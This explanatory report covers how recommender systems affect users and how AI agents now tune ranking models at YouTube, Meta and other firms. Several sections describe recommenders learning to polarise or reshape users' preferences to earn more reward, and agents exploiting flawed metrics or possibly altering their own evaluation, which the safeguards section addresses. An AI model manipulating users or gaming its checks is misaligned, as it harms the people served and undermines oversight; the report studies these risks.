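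"Optimal" refers only to the model's error. In the football example, the optimal model makes fans more predictable, but not necessarily happier. A method that searched for this model would push their behaviour further than plain retraining does. The theorems also assume that a given model produces the same data whenever the company uses it. Recommendation can break this assumption because people may keep habits from an earlier feed, as those who had followed new accounts under X's algorithm did.

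### Could a system gain by changing its users?

Retraining changes the football fans only as a side effect. A system that learns to maximise reward over a long period could learn to change its users, because people who are more predictable or easier to please will bring it more reward later. This could happen without the designers intending it, if they reward engagement and let the system learn what increases it.

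*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies how such an incentive can take effect even in a system meant to optimise only present results. It uses a simple game in which a learner repeatedly chooses whether to gain half a point now and lose a full point in the next round. A learner that optimises only the current round should always take the half point, and ordinary learners did.

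The researchers then trained many learners side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many learners gave up the quick gain. Each still adjusted to the current round, but the selection favoured learners whose past choices had left them in a better position. Q-learning also failed the test in three of five runs without any selection, because its current choices were correlated with its previous ones.

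Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated news site. Selecting recommenders by the accuracy of their predictions made them more accurate sooner. Readers' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. The simulation assumes that seeing an article always increases interest in similar ones, so it shows that selection can speed up a change that is already possible, not that real readers change in this way. Moving the learners between different copies of the environment, so that they didn't benefit from their own past influence, largely solved the problem in the simple game but not on the news site.

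Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, formally defined the concern. In their causal diagram, a recommendation can change a user's opinions, which affect later clicks and therefore the reward. User tampering is "learnable" if the system can raise its expected reward by influencing opinions. A system "exploits" it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend from the same training if recommendations couldn't change opinions.

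They then simulated a recommender that offers 30 political articles in sequence, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking any other. Each right-wing article raises this user's chance of clicking left-wing ones, up to a maximum of 75%. Left-wing articles likewise make right-wing users more likely to click right-wing ones.

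Suppose each right-wing article raises the user's chance of clicking left-wing ones by a tenth (an invented figure). A system that shows 22 left-wing articles gets 22 × 0.4 = 8.8 clicks on average. If it shows seven right-wing articles first, those bring only 0.7 clicks on average, but they raise the chance of a click on each left-wing article to the maximum of 0.75. The remaining 15 articles bring 15 × 0.75 = 11.25 clicks, for a total of almost 12.

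The trained system learned this kind of strategy. With left-wing users, it spent about a quarter of the session testing what they liked, another quarter showing mostly right-wing articles, and the rest showing left-wing ones. It swapped the two kinds of article for right-wing users. It didn't use the strategy on centrists, because nothing it showed could polarise them.

A much simpler policy, which recommended ten articles at random and then stuck with the most successful source, earned almost as much reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because the system kept learning to polarise people anyway. But it also means that, at least in this simulation, a company could avoid polarising people with little loss of reward. The diagram shows only that tampering is possible in principle. The tampering in the simulation depends on how users are assumed to react to opposing views. That assumption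 is loosely based on research into social media, but it is much simpler than real opinion change.

A system could be rewarded for what users would have enjoyed before it influenced them, but someone who develops a genuine interest in politics would then keep getting too little of it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried a compromise in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They trained a model on past choices to predict how users' preferences would change under a new recommender. They then scored each recommendation against three sets of preferences: the user's current ones, the ones the user started with, and the ones the user would have developed with random recommendations. The last set is a rough stand-in for how tastes would develop without a recommender.

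The table gives results for simulated users. The "short-term" system maximised only immediate engagement, while the "penalised" system maximised the sum of all three scores over time.

| Recommendations judged by | Short-term | Long-term | Long-term, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

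The long-term system got the most engagement, but its recommendations would have been worthless by the users' original preferences. The short-term system also shifted preferences, though less, so optimising only for the short term doesn't remove the problem. The penalty prevented most of the shift and reduced engagement by about 30%.

Users in this simulation tend to adopt preferences that are convenient for them, and some preferences make their choices more predictable. Carroll and colleagues say they chose this set-up so that a long-term system would act on its incentive to manipulate. Their results therefore show that the penalty can work when manipulation occurs, but they don't measure how often it occurs.

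Real systems offer less opportunity for this kind of strategy. YouTube's REINFORCE recommender counted rewards for only a few hours, so it would have received none for a change in taste whose benefits came a month later, and OneRec doesn't count rewards from later pages. Live tests might have an effect like the selection in Krueger and colleagues' simulations, because users stay in the same group for the whole test and a version that made its users easier to please would score better, though a two-week test would reward only quick changes.

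### What bots can show about YouTube

Critics have accused YouTube of leading viewers to ever more extreme videos. Many early studies tested this by following chains of recommendations from a starting video. According to *Systematic review*, an overview of research on YouTube and problematic content, most of these studies did not consider personalisation. Studies that leave it out can show that a chain of recommendations to extreme videos exists, but not whether the system would recommend those videos to a particular person.

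Viewing records alone don't show whether someone who watched ten far-right videos in a row was looking for them or following the system's suggestions. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) used automated accounts to separate these explanations. They took real viewing histories from a panel of almost 88,000 Americans and had four bots watch the same 60 videos from one person's history. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. Of the other three, one followed the top recommendation in the sidebar, one a random sidebar recommendation, and one a random homepage recommendation.

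The researchers did this for 125 histories, 93 of them from heavy viewers of far-right videos. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person. The difference was small for centrists and largest for the most partisan viewers. Following recommendations for longer didn't lead to more extreme videos.

In another experiment, bots watched 30 far-right videos and then switched to videos from a centrist's history. Far-right videos largely disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. A longer far-right history made the homepage slower to adjust but did not slow the sidebar.

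This is good evidence that YouTube was not pushing people beyond their existing tastes at the time, but weaker evidence about where those tastes came from, because earlier recommendations may already have influenced the viewing histories that the bots copied. Bots also have no opinions, so the study could not test whether recommendations change what people think. Hosseinmardi and colleagues note that their findings apply only to YouTube after 2019, when it changed its algorithm and claimed to have cut viewing of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50–70%. The bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and the histories came only from desktop computers.

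Other audits have looked for political bias, with varying results. *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* describes an experiment with 360 bots that simulated users from far left to far right. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* reports that TikTok's recommendations to bots skewed towards Republican content. Such skews could matter a great deal in an election, but they don't show that people's views move in the same direction.

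### Do slanted recommendations change opinions?

To find out whether recommendations change people's opinions, researchers have to change the recommendations and then ask people what they think. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people in all, run on a site built to look like YouTube. In three of them, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more from lists of recommendations. For some people, three of the four recommendations on each list agreed with the video they had just watched. Others got two from each side.

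The slanted lists changed what people watched. Conservatives with slanted lists chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often than conservatives with balanced lists, about the difference that random picking would produce. Liberals with slanted lists chose liberal videos 6 points more often than liberals with balanced lists. In one of the studies, moderates who had started with a liberal video stayed 7.3 minutes longer with slanted lists, a large effect given an average session of 23 minutes.

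Opinions hardly changed in the three experiments, which could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Most effects were not statistically significant. The exceptions came from one of the minimum-wage studies, where slanted lists shifted opinions in a conservative direction by 0.03 among conservatives and by 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video.

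The survey questions could detect a change. Giving moderates a conservative first video instead of a liberal one had estimated effects two or three times as large as the smallest algorithmic effect the studies could reliably detect. Twenty-three minutes of exposure is also long for this kind of research. Across ten years of comparable experiments in the same journal, Liu and colleagues found a median of 101 seconds.

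The fourth experiment tested the idea of a "rabbit hole" by assigning people to sequences of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. Across all four experiments, the researchers found only minimal changes in attitudes. The real recommendations they collected from YouTube didn't become more extreme either, and were slightly more moderate after extreme videos.

### Why years could differ from days

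A near-zero result after one session is compatible with very different long-term effects. Suppose each daily session moves a person's opinion by 0.0005, a fortieth of the smallest effect these experiments could reliably detect. If these changes last and add up, the total after 200 days is 0.1, twice the largest algorithmic effect that Liu and colleagues reported for moderates. But if half of the accumulated change fades every day, the total never exceeds 0.001.

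An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. If recommendations moved 1% of viewers by 0.5, halfway across the scale, the average would change by only 0.005. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects on small, vulnerable groups or effects of long exposure. They cite a longer experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges led people to watch more balanced news but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. This result makes large effects less likely, but the experiment didn't test years of personalised recommendations.

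Most participants in any such study have already used ranked feeds for years, so the experiment measures only the effect of slightly more or less exposure to them. It also can't detect changes that affect both groups. If a ranking system leads creators to make angrier videos, for example, people in both groups will see angrier videos.

### How creators adapt to the score

Creators have a stronger reason than viewers to respond to a ranking system, because their audience and often their income depend on it. Suppose a useful post and a dull one each reach 1,000 people, and the useful one gets 30 replies and the dull one 10. If the dull post's creator then asks everyone to reply with their home town and gets 40 replies, a formula that rewards replies will favour the dull post.

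Retraining doesn't solve this. The new model will correctly predict that 4% of people reply to such posts, so its training loss may stay low, but a reply no longer indicates that the reader found the post valuable.

Ranking can change what people publish. When YouTube ranked videos by clicks, for example, uploaders made misleading thumbnails. After Facebook changed its ranking in 2018, a Polish political party estimated how much more negative its own posts had become. But the estimate is self-reported and has no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the shift Facebook caused. A stronger test would change the scoring for randomly chosen creators and compare what they then published with what other creators published.

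Audiences can change along with the content. Krueger and colleagues describe how a news outlet that publishes inflammatory stories may attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away. Its measured engagement can then rise even if nobody has changed their mind, because the people who disliked the stories and ignored them have left.

Companies try to recognise content made to exploit the ranking score, as X does with its labels for bait. In 2026, LinkedIn announced a ranking system that uses language models to work out what a post is about. Social Media Today reports that LinkedIn also planned to filter out engagement bait over the following months, such as posts that tell readers to comment "Yes" if they agree, or that attach an unrelated video. It also planned to rank recycled "thought leadership" posts lower if they add little insight.

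LinkedIn's announcement gave no results, and creators will also adapt to the filter. Someone who can no longer ask for a "Yes" can ask a pointless question instead. Perdomo and colleagues simulated loan applicants who similarly alter details, such as their number of credit lines, to get a better score from a bank. The easier these details are to change, the more applicants change them, and the less likely repeated retraining is to reach a stable model. So a filter that creators can evade by rewording a sentence will need constant updating, while one they can satisfy only by writing a better post should last longer.

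## What happens when AI agents adjust the ranking?

Engineers have long used automatic search to tune the numbers in a ranking system, but people had to redesign its models and rewards. In 2026, several companies described ranking agents that now do much of this redesign work. A ranking agent uses a language model to propose a change to a ranking system, write the code and test it. Most of these agents change the software that picks the videos or ads a user sees, rather than picking them directly.

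Companies want agents to adjust ranking models mainly because doing it by hand is slow. In *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking*, Gao, Sunkara and colleagues (2026) explain that a large advertising system like Meta's contains dozens of models with different data and designs. Trying one idea on one model takes a senior engineer days or weeks, so an idea that works on one model may take a long time to reach the others.

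### YouTube: a fast loop and a slow loop

Wang and colleagues built YouTube's agents on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agents take over the engineers' half of the two-level problem described earlier, searching for the configuration that does best on the launch metric. Training a candidate takes hours, but its effect on users takes days or weeks to appear, so the team divided the search between two agents.

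In the fast loop, the offline agent runs every five minutes to propose changes, start training jobs or score models that have finished training. In the slow loop, the online agent ranks all the candidates once a day and chooses the best few for A/B tests. It then trains these models, assigns users to the tests and collects the results. If a candidate drops out of the top group, the agent ends that candidate's test.

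Both agents share a record, the Experiment Journal, which lists every configuration with its offline score and any live results. This lets the offline agent avoid the kinds of changes that looked good in training but failed with users.

The journal made a large difference in a trial of the offline agent. Each version of the agent tried 70 ideas for improving one part of the model, in six separate runs. With the full history, the agent reached an average normalised loss of −0.84, where lower is better. Without any history, it reached 1.05, and the uncertainty ranges did not overlap. The prompt also describes the agent as a "brilliant and innovative" scientist. Wang and colleagues think this helps, but the trial can't confirm it, because the version without the description scored −0.52, with a range from −1.43 to 0.38 that includes −0.84.

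The offline agent works through three personas, each with its own instructions and tools. A single persona given the whole codebase began to make things up once its prompt reached about 400,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Each persona typically changes about ten lines of a model definition about 1,000 lines long.

| Persona | What it changes | How it scores a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | The procedure that adjusts parameters during training | Loss |
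| Architecture | The structure of the neural network | Loss |
| Reward | The formula that defines a good outcome | A proxy, such as correlation with long watches |

### Judging a reward written by an AI

The first two personas don't change the reward, so they can compare candidates by loss. The reward persona can't, because a smaller loss may only mean that the new reward is easier to predict. For example, a reward that gave every video exactly one point would have the lowest loss, but a model trained on it would learn nothing about what users like.

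The reward persona therefore needs a measure that stays the same when the reward changes. One such measure is long-watch correlation, which shows how closely a model's scores match whether people watched a video for longer than a set time. In the invented example below, models A and B were trained on different rewards.

| Video | Long watch? | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
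| 1 | Yes | 0.6 | 8 |
| 2 | No | 0.7 | 3 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.4 | 7 |
| 4 | No | 0.3 | 2 |

Model A's scores average 0.5 both for videos with long watches and for those without, so their correlation with long watches is 0. Model B's correlation is 0.98. Its scores are about ten times as large as Model A's, but that doesn't affect the correlation.

The persona gets its ideas by searching user logs. It might compare the watch time of videos that people shared with that of videos they didn't, and then write a reward that uses sharing. The reward that YouTube adopted multiplies the old formula by a new factor:

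reward = new factor × (A + B) × C

Wang and colleagues say that the factor reflects whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site, but they have blanked out most of its definition. The visible part has the form

new factor = max(minimum, 1 − x/c)

where x is a quantity that can't be negative. The factor thus falls as x grows, until it reaches a minimum. If x were the minutes since the viewer last touched the screen and c were 60, half an hour without a touch would halve the reward. That would be a sensible way to discount videos that play while the viewer is asleep, but outsiders can't tell what x really is.

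The proxy also limits which rewards get a live test. A reward that favours short, useful videos could correlate poorly with long watches and so never be tested on the users who would have liked those videos. Wang and colleagues mention other possible proxies, such as correlation with retention or repeat viewing, which would favour different rewards.

When the agents only had to tune the numbers in an existing reward, they skipped the offline score and relied on live tests. In two weeks, they found values for four settings that improved both of the team's main metrics. Engineers had tried for several months and failed to do this.

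### Small gains, many more experiments

The table shows the four changes to one part of YouTube that significantly raised the site-wide metric, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Change | Site-wide metric | Metric for this part of YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| New optimiser | +0.06% (0.03 to 0.09) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
| New network structure | +0.06% (0.02 to 0.11) | +0.14% (0.08 to 0.21) |
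| New reward | +0.05% (0.02 to 0.08) | +0.17% (0.13 to 0.22) |
| New settings for the reward | +0.05% (0.01 to 0.08) | +0.21% (0.13 to 0.29) |

Both metrics are useful because one part of YouTube can gain at the expense of the rest, as tests of the Learned Ranking Function showed. The agents' gains are tiny, as most gains on a mature system are. On average, their changes did better than 64% of the team's manual launches in the previous six months on the site-wide metric, and better than 73% on the local one.

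With the agents, the team went from between 1 and 10 experiments a week to about 100. Wang and colleagues report that an experiment used to take between 1 and 10 hours of an engineer's time and now takes none, though all these figures are rough orders of magnitude. The language model cost about $20,000 over six months, much less than an engineer's salary. But each candidate needs as much computing power to train as before, so the computing bill grows with the number of candidates.

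Engineers still give the offline agent an initial research idea and review the results of the live tests. The online agent's prompt lists the live metrics in order of importance and sets guardrails, such as that another metric may rise by no more than 1%.

### Meta: a thousand changes to search suggestions

*MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes a similar project at Meta. The project's agents improved a model that ranks the search suggestions people see after they tap the search bar but before they type. The agents run on Claude Opus 4.8, a language model from Anthropic.

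The first version of the system judged each candidate by how well it predicted clicks. It kept 10 of 64 changes, but these offline gains did not reliably carry over to users. The measure gave too much credit for predicting clicks on direct-navigation results, which are trivially easy to predict. The agents couldn't discover this themselves because they saw only offline scores. Engineers found the problem and wrote a new objective:

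objective = 0.3 × error in predicting clicks + 0.7 × error in predicting later actions

The later actions are what users do after clicking a suggestion. They got the larger weight because, in earlier experiments, better predictions of these actions had correlated more strongly with better live results than better predictions of clicks had. The initial errors were 0.7056 for clicks and 0.6421 for later actions, so the objective started at 0.3 × 0.7056 + 0.7 × 0.6421 = 0.661.

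In each round, the second version usually tried seven changes at once and also trained an unchanged copy of the model. It accepted any change that lowered the objective by at least 0.0005 compared with the copy. In 31 days, it tested 1,097 changes and accepted 325. The final model scored about 0.639, an improvement of 3.4%. The whole process took about 360,000 hours of GPU time.

Some of the largest gains came from changes to the training loss. In one case, the agents raised the weight of later actions in the loss from 2.5 to 3. They could do this because the loss only guides training. The 0.3 and 0.7 in the objective, which engineers had fixed, determined whether a change counted as an improvement.

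Many of the 325 accepted changes may have passed by chance. Li and colleagues based the threshold of 0.0005 on the average difference between repeated runs of the same model. If such differences follow a bell curve, a change with no effect would pass about one time in five. If all 325 gains had been real and added up, the objective would have fallen by at least 0.16, seven times the actual improvement. Chance may not explain the whole gap, because the final model doesn't include every accepted change and the effects of similar changes overlap. Li and colleagues treat accepted changes as steps in a search, not as proven improvements.

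The live test is better evidence because it measured the final model on real users. Over about a week, search volume rose by 0.23%, with a margin of error of 0.15 percentage points. Later actions also moved in the right direction, but Li and colleagues give no figure. That omission is a little disappointing because the agents' objective gave these actions most of its weight.

The new model also made the suggestions appear more slowly, though Li and colleagues don't say by how much. The agents' objective didn't include speed, so the delay didn't count against the model. Meta's engineers had to decide whether the extra searches were worth the delay, and they launched the model.

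Engineers also redirected the agents during both campaigns. When the first version failed eight times in a row to improve the optimiser, they told it to work on the model's structure instead. They added ideas when progress stalled and kept a list of what hadn't worked. Even so, the second version found its best model well before the end of the campaign, and the remaining rounds did not improve on it.

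### Agents for ads, video and games

In March 2026, Meta announced its Ranking Engineer Agent for advertising models. The company says the agent "doubled average model accuracy" across six models and allowed three engineers to propose improvements for eight models, work that previously required two engineers per model. Meta doesn't define "accuracy" in the announcement. It may mean that the agent's improvements were twice as large as those from the usual methods, which would be a much smaller gain than making the models twice as accurate.

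Measured gains from a related project are much smaller. Gao and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the Ranking Engineer Agent, report that their agent reduced the prediction error of one experimental model by 0.44% to 2.56%. They also say the agent completed "multiple times" as many experiments per engineer as the manual process, but they don't give a number.

*AgentX* (2026) describes a system at Kuaishou in which one agent proposes experiments, another writes the code, and a third runs the A/B test and judges the result. Another part of the system revises the agents' instructions based on past runs. In three weeks, the system turned 374 ideas into 10 changes fit for launch. Kuaishou credits these with a 0.561% increase in time spent in its app and more than 100 million yuan in additional revenue a year.

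The Chinese company NetEase uses agents more cautiously on DASHEN, its app for gaming communities. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes a "council" of agents that propose changes and criticise each other's proposals. Other parts of the system write the code, train the model and test it on recorded data. Engineers then choose which candidates go to an A/B test and which to launch. The agents have completed 1,586 evaluations, and nine launches followed. In eight of the nine, the total time people spent on content rose by 1.0% to 1.7%. These gains are much larger than YouTube's, but Zhang and colleagues publish no margins of error and can't trace each launch to a particular offline experiment.

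Zhang and colleagues also describe a "KEEP ratchet", in which noise can build up when agents work for months without a break. If a useless change looks good by luck and the agent accepts it, the changed model becomes the baseline for the next experiment. If this happens five times and each change appears to add 0.001 to the score, the records show a gain of 0.005 although the model is no better. Their software could have raised its threshold to allow for noise, but this function was switched off during the period they studied. They now recommend repeating a test before a change becomes the new baseline.

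### An agent that adjusts the live system

The agents described so far mostly work on a model and wait for people to approve the result. *CORAL* (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Meta that changes the settings of a live recommender every three days, without an engineer approving each change.

On one video service, the agent decides how many candidates each retrieval source may contribute within a total budget. One source might find videos similar to those a user has watched, and another might find currently popular videos. The agent proposes shifting the budget from sources whose candidates rarely lead to real viewing to sources whose candidates often do. A separate program then checks the proposal and, if it exceeds the total budget, replaces it with the closest one that doesn't. After three days, the agent compares the results with earlier ones and uses the comparison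 in its next decision.

The first proposal slightly increased watch time but not the number of viewing sessions. In the second round, the agent moved too much of the budget and the gain disappeared. After several more rounds, sessions were 0.16% higher and watch time was 0.15% higher than in the control group, at no extra serving cost. The agent later set separate budgets for different kinds of users, which raised sessions among new users with little history by 0.23%.

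On another service, Azhar and colleagues gave the agent nearly the opposite task, to cut costs without reducing engagement. The agent chose how much computing power to use for each group of users. This saved millions of dollars a year, and engagement did not change significantly.

The agent's memory covers only the last three cycles, or nine days. It can therefore detect that a change reduces viewing within a few days, but not that users slowly lose interest. The effects of clickbait and irrelevant notifications at Facebook, described earlier, took far longer than nine days to appear. Azhar and colleagues chose the three-day cycle and three-cycle memory as sensible defaults and have not yet tested other values.

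### Mostly known improvements

Most of the evidence so far comes from companies describing their own systems. *AutoRSE* (Tian, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside comparison. Agents were given six working recommenders, each with a public dataset, and 12 hours on one GPU to improve each recommender. The agents used three language models in seven set-ups.

Accuracy on hidden test data rose by an average of 16.1% across all six tasks, with fairly consistent gains on five of them. The gain was 29.2% on recommenders that generate items much as OneRec does, but only 3.1% on those that predict clicks. Tian and colleagues think this is because earlier researchers had already refined the click models, while the newer designs still had a lot of room for tuning.

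On the sixth task, which combines search and recommendation, five of the seven set-ups made the recommender worse. Improving one half of the task often harmed the other. Real ranking systems also have to balance several goals, so this failure is a reason for caution.

Tian and colleagues then used a language model to classify 4,425 of the agents' experiments. In 91.7% of them, the agents made routine engineering refinements, such as averaging several models or tuning a setting. Only 1.0% of the experiments changed the objective function that guides training. Agents that received a library of ideas from published research and competitions scored 13.35% higher than agents that had to choose among their own ideas.

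This fits the experience at Meta, where Li and colleagues were impressed that their agents tried structures the team had never used. The agents had taken them from published research and other companies. Finding a known idea and making it work on a new model is valuable, especially when engineers have no time to try it. On their own, the agents in the benchmark rarely changed the objective, which helps to explain why YouTube needed a persona explicitly instructed to work on the reward.

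The 16.1% gain on the benchmark can't be compared with the 0.05% gain at YouTube. The benchmark measures prediction on recorded data, while YouTube measured how real users responded to a system its engineers had already spent years improving.

### Which objective do the agents serve?

In all the live systems, people choose the measure of success and the agents look for ways to raise it.

| System | Measure of success with users | What people still do |
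|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Undisclosed site-wide and local metrics | Supply initial ideas, review live tests |
| Meta, search suggestions | Search volume and later actions | Set the objective, redirect the search, run the live test, review the final model |
| Kuaishou | A/B test results, including time in the app | Review proposals before they reach users |
| NetEase | Use of content, including time spent | Set objectives and guardrails, choose candidates for live tests, approve launches |
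| Meta, live settings | Sessions and watch time, or serving cost | Set the goal and the budget, supervise |

Azhar and colleagues use engagement as the objective, but say that the operator sets it and that their method would work with any other objective. The same agent could presumably raise survey ratings if a company measured them often enough. *AgentX* presents A/B results as the best available reward because they match "real business gains", and adds that the target shifts as the company's goals change.

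YouTube's description is less clear. Wang and colleagues define the goal as long-term user satisfaction, but also say that their rewards target "long-term user engagement". The reward persona looks for signals that predict engagement, and launches are decided on unnamed "business metrics". These may well include survey answers, since the team lists surveys among the roughly 100 signals and combinations that a reward could use. But the published results can't show whether viewers became more satisfied or only watched more. As the potato-chip model described earlier shows, viewing can rise while its value to the viewer falls.

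Search volume at Meta is just as hard to interpret. A good suggestion can remind someone of a question they wanted to ask or save them typing, but a suggestion about celebrity gossip can also start a search they had no wish to make before seeing it. People may also search more because the first results were poor, as Bing's engineers learned from their bug. The weight on later actions should help exclude suggestions that lead nowhere, but gossip can hold people's attention after the click too.

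Agents make a poor choice of metric more harmful. If a metric rewards something bad for users, a team that tries five changes a week will find few ways to exploit the flaw, and may notice it before it does much harm. Agents that try 100 changes a week will find more ways to exploit it, even without intending to. The same speed would help users if the metric were good, because a team could test many more rewards based on surveys or return visits than engineers have time to write.

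### What the safeguards cover

NetEase has the most detailed protection against agents that interfere with their own evaluation. According to Zhang and colleagues, the agents may edit only certain files, and a separate program rejects any proposal that would alter a fixed objective or the evaluation code. Ordinary software, not a language model, extracts the results and decides whether a candidate passes. A candidate that harms a protected metric too much fails, even if it does well otherwise. Kuaishou applies a similar rule in its live tests.

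YouTube's guardrails, by contrast, are instructions in the online agent's prompt. A language model can misinterpret an instruction or fail to follow it, so these guardrails depend heavily on the engineers who review the results. At Meta, the Ranking Engineer Agent must get approval for its computing budget, and Gao and colleagues let an engineer stop or change the work after every stage.

These checks can stop broken code, overspending and damage to any metric that someone thought to protect, but they can't show that the main metric is wrong. Engineers at Meta noticed that the first search objective was misleading only because they compared offline gains with live results. An equally misleading live metric would be harder to catch, because that would take evidence from outside the test, such as surveys or much longer experiments. Li and colleagues acknowledge in a checklist attached to their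 paper that they have not yet discussed the risks of a badly specified reward, or of fitting the model too closely to evaluation data that the agents repeatedly use.

None of the companies reports whether users felt better served after the agents took over, and none has published a test in which engineers and agents worked on the same system with the same computing budget. YouTube's comparison with earlier manual launches comes closest, but the agents and engineers worked on different ideas, and the agents could run many more experiments. The companies also have an interest in presenting their systems as successful, and failed projects are less likely to become papers. The live tests are still fairly good evidence that agents can raise a metric a company has chosen.

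## How is automated adjustment expected to develop?

Most published expectations about ranking agents come from the people who build them. Wang and colleagues at YouTube expect engineers to leave model improvements to agents and concentrate on guardrails, ethical limits and long-term aims. Li and colleagues at Meta expect engineers to become "research directors" who set the objective, find out why experiments fail and decide what to launch, though neither team gives a date for these changes.

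Zhang and colleagues at NetEase want agents to turn a request for an improvement into a candidate ready for launch review, but engineers still choose which candidates to test on users and which to launch. The team expects the models and tools to keep changing while the rules on what agents may do stay in place. *EvoRec* (2026) goes further, describing agents that improve a recommender continuously "without human intervention" and also revise their own library of methods. Both are ways to reach a goal, so someone presumably still has to choose the goal.

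Li and colleagues also expect progress to compound. They expect better agents to produce more successful changes, and the results to show which offline gains carry over to real users, which would help improve the agents further. But this evidence accumulates slowly. Their main campaign lasted a month and ended in one live test of the combined result.

### What could slow the agents down

Agents can produce ideas faster, but they can't give a site more users or make people's habits change sooner. Suppose a site has enough traffic to test 20 changes a month. If its engineers come up with 40, half get a live test. If agents come up with 1,000, only 2% do, and an offline score eliminates the rest, so errors in that score matter much more.

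Training also takes time. A typical candidate at Meta needed about three and a half hours to train and evaluate. Running seven at once let the agents try more ideas, but they still waited just as long for each result, which they needed to decide what to try next. Another 2,798 attempts failed or had to start again, mostly because of temporary faults in the computing infrastructure.

More computing power doesn't help once a campaign's good ideas have run out. Li and colleagues think further progress will require new models to work on, more research into possible changes, or teams of agents. Tian and colleagues saw similar limits in their benchmark, where agents made most of their gains in the first six of 12 hours. Separate runs of the same agent often levelled off at different scores, perhaps because each got stuck refining one idea.

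Tian and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by having an agent propose eight ideas at a time and pursue the best two or three. The average score rose by less than 1%, and results got worse on two of the six tasks, whereas the library of known ideas mentioned earlier helped on all six. But the agent in these tests used only DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had scored lower in the main benchmark than Claude Opus 4.8 with the same software. It also had no internet access, while Meta's agents could search published papers for ideas.

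The gap between offline and live results may be the hardest limit to remove. Li and colleagues report that their agents can't predict which offline gains will carry over to live use, beyond what the objective set by engineers already captures. Better surrogate metrics would make short live tests more informative, but companies need long tests to develop and check those metrics.

### Can simulated users replace real ones?

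Companies could also test changes on simulated users, which are language models that act as customers. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Woven by Toyota, a technology company owned by the carmaker. The system infers a person's age, occupation and personality from their past choices, then invents a daily schedule for them. The schedule determines when and where the simulated person opens the app, how hungry or tired they are, and how much they can spend. The simulated person then browses page by page until they decide to leave.

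The researchers checked the system against 55 past A/B tests on a large food recommendation platform. For each test, they created one simulated user for every real one, using only information from before the test. They compared how many pages simulated and real users visited under each ranking method. The simulated results were closer to the real ones than those from three competing simulators.

That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the simulation is accurate enough to decide which changes to launch. Each past test covered thousands of sessions, which is probably enough to detect differences of several percent, but the agents' changes at YouTube each raised the site-wide metric by about 0.05%. A simulator might therefore be able to rule out a clearly bad change but not choose between two good ones. The number of pages visited is also a poor measure of whether people were glad they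 visited them.

In another experiment, Bougie and colleagues used the simulator to choose settings for a live system. With these settings, the average viewing ratio was 0.589, compared with 0.521 under the old settings and 0.535 under settings chosen by a standard offline measure. These are big improvements, but the researchers give no margins of error.

They call simulated users "a complement, not a replacement" for real feedback, especially from groups that language models portray poorly. Their simulated users also sometimes give false information about rare or newly added items. This is a serious weakness because companies have little real feedback on such items and would find simulated feedback most useful there.

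Other researchers are also divided between optimism and caution. *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation* (2026) describes simulated users that look at images and get tired, and claims "strong potential" for testing changes on them. *Thought-Augmented Planning for LLM-Powered Interactive Recommender Agent* (2025) uses simulated users to save time and money, but acknowledges that they still differ from real ones.

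Agents could make these differences worse. If they tune a ranking against simulated users for weeks, they may find changes that improve results only in the simulation. Kuaishou had a similar problem when it trained OneRec on predicted viewing, which rose far more than actual watch time. A company that relies on simulated users will still need to check its results regularly with real ones.

### Feeds that take instructions

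Language models also let users tell a ranking system what they want. In October 2026, Meta introduced "Your algorithm" on Facebook, which lets people add and manage the topics they want to see in their feed and in Reels, Facebook's short videos. When they tap "Interested" or "Not interested" on a post, Facebook may ask what they liked or disliked, and they can answer in their own words. Meta says recommendations then change within the same session.

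LinkedIn uses language models to interpret both posts and members' interests. Social Media Today gives the example of a member interested in electrical engineering who often reads about small nuclear reactors. A keyword-based system might miss the connection between these topics, but a language model can detect it and find related posts on power grids or renewable energy. LinkedIn also expects better recommendations for new members, who have little history to learn from. A system that analyses content can recommend a good post before anyone has clicked it, so a post's success should depend less on whether it happens to get early clicks.

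Understanding a post or an instruction doesn't necessarily change the objective. The simplest way to use an instruction is to give it to the model that predicts what people will do:

score = sum of weight × P(action, given history and instruction)

Suppose a user asks for less celebrity gossip. Before the request, the model estimates a 12% chance that the user will click on a gossip post and a 7% chance for a science post. Afterwards, it lowers the gossip estimate to 9%, because people who make such requests often still click on gossip when they see it. If the system ranks only by predicted clicks, the gossip post stays on top, even though the request has improved the prediction.

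The company could instead subtract a penalty from any post that goes against the request. With a penalty of 0.05, the gossip post would score 0.09 − 0.05 = 0.04 and fall below the science post at 0.07. The request would then count even when the user's behaviour contradicts it. Meta says it combines what people type with what it infers from their behaviour, which is compatible with either method.

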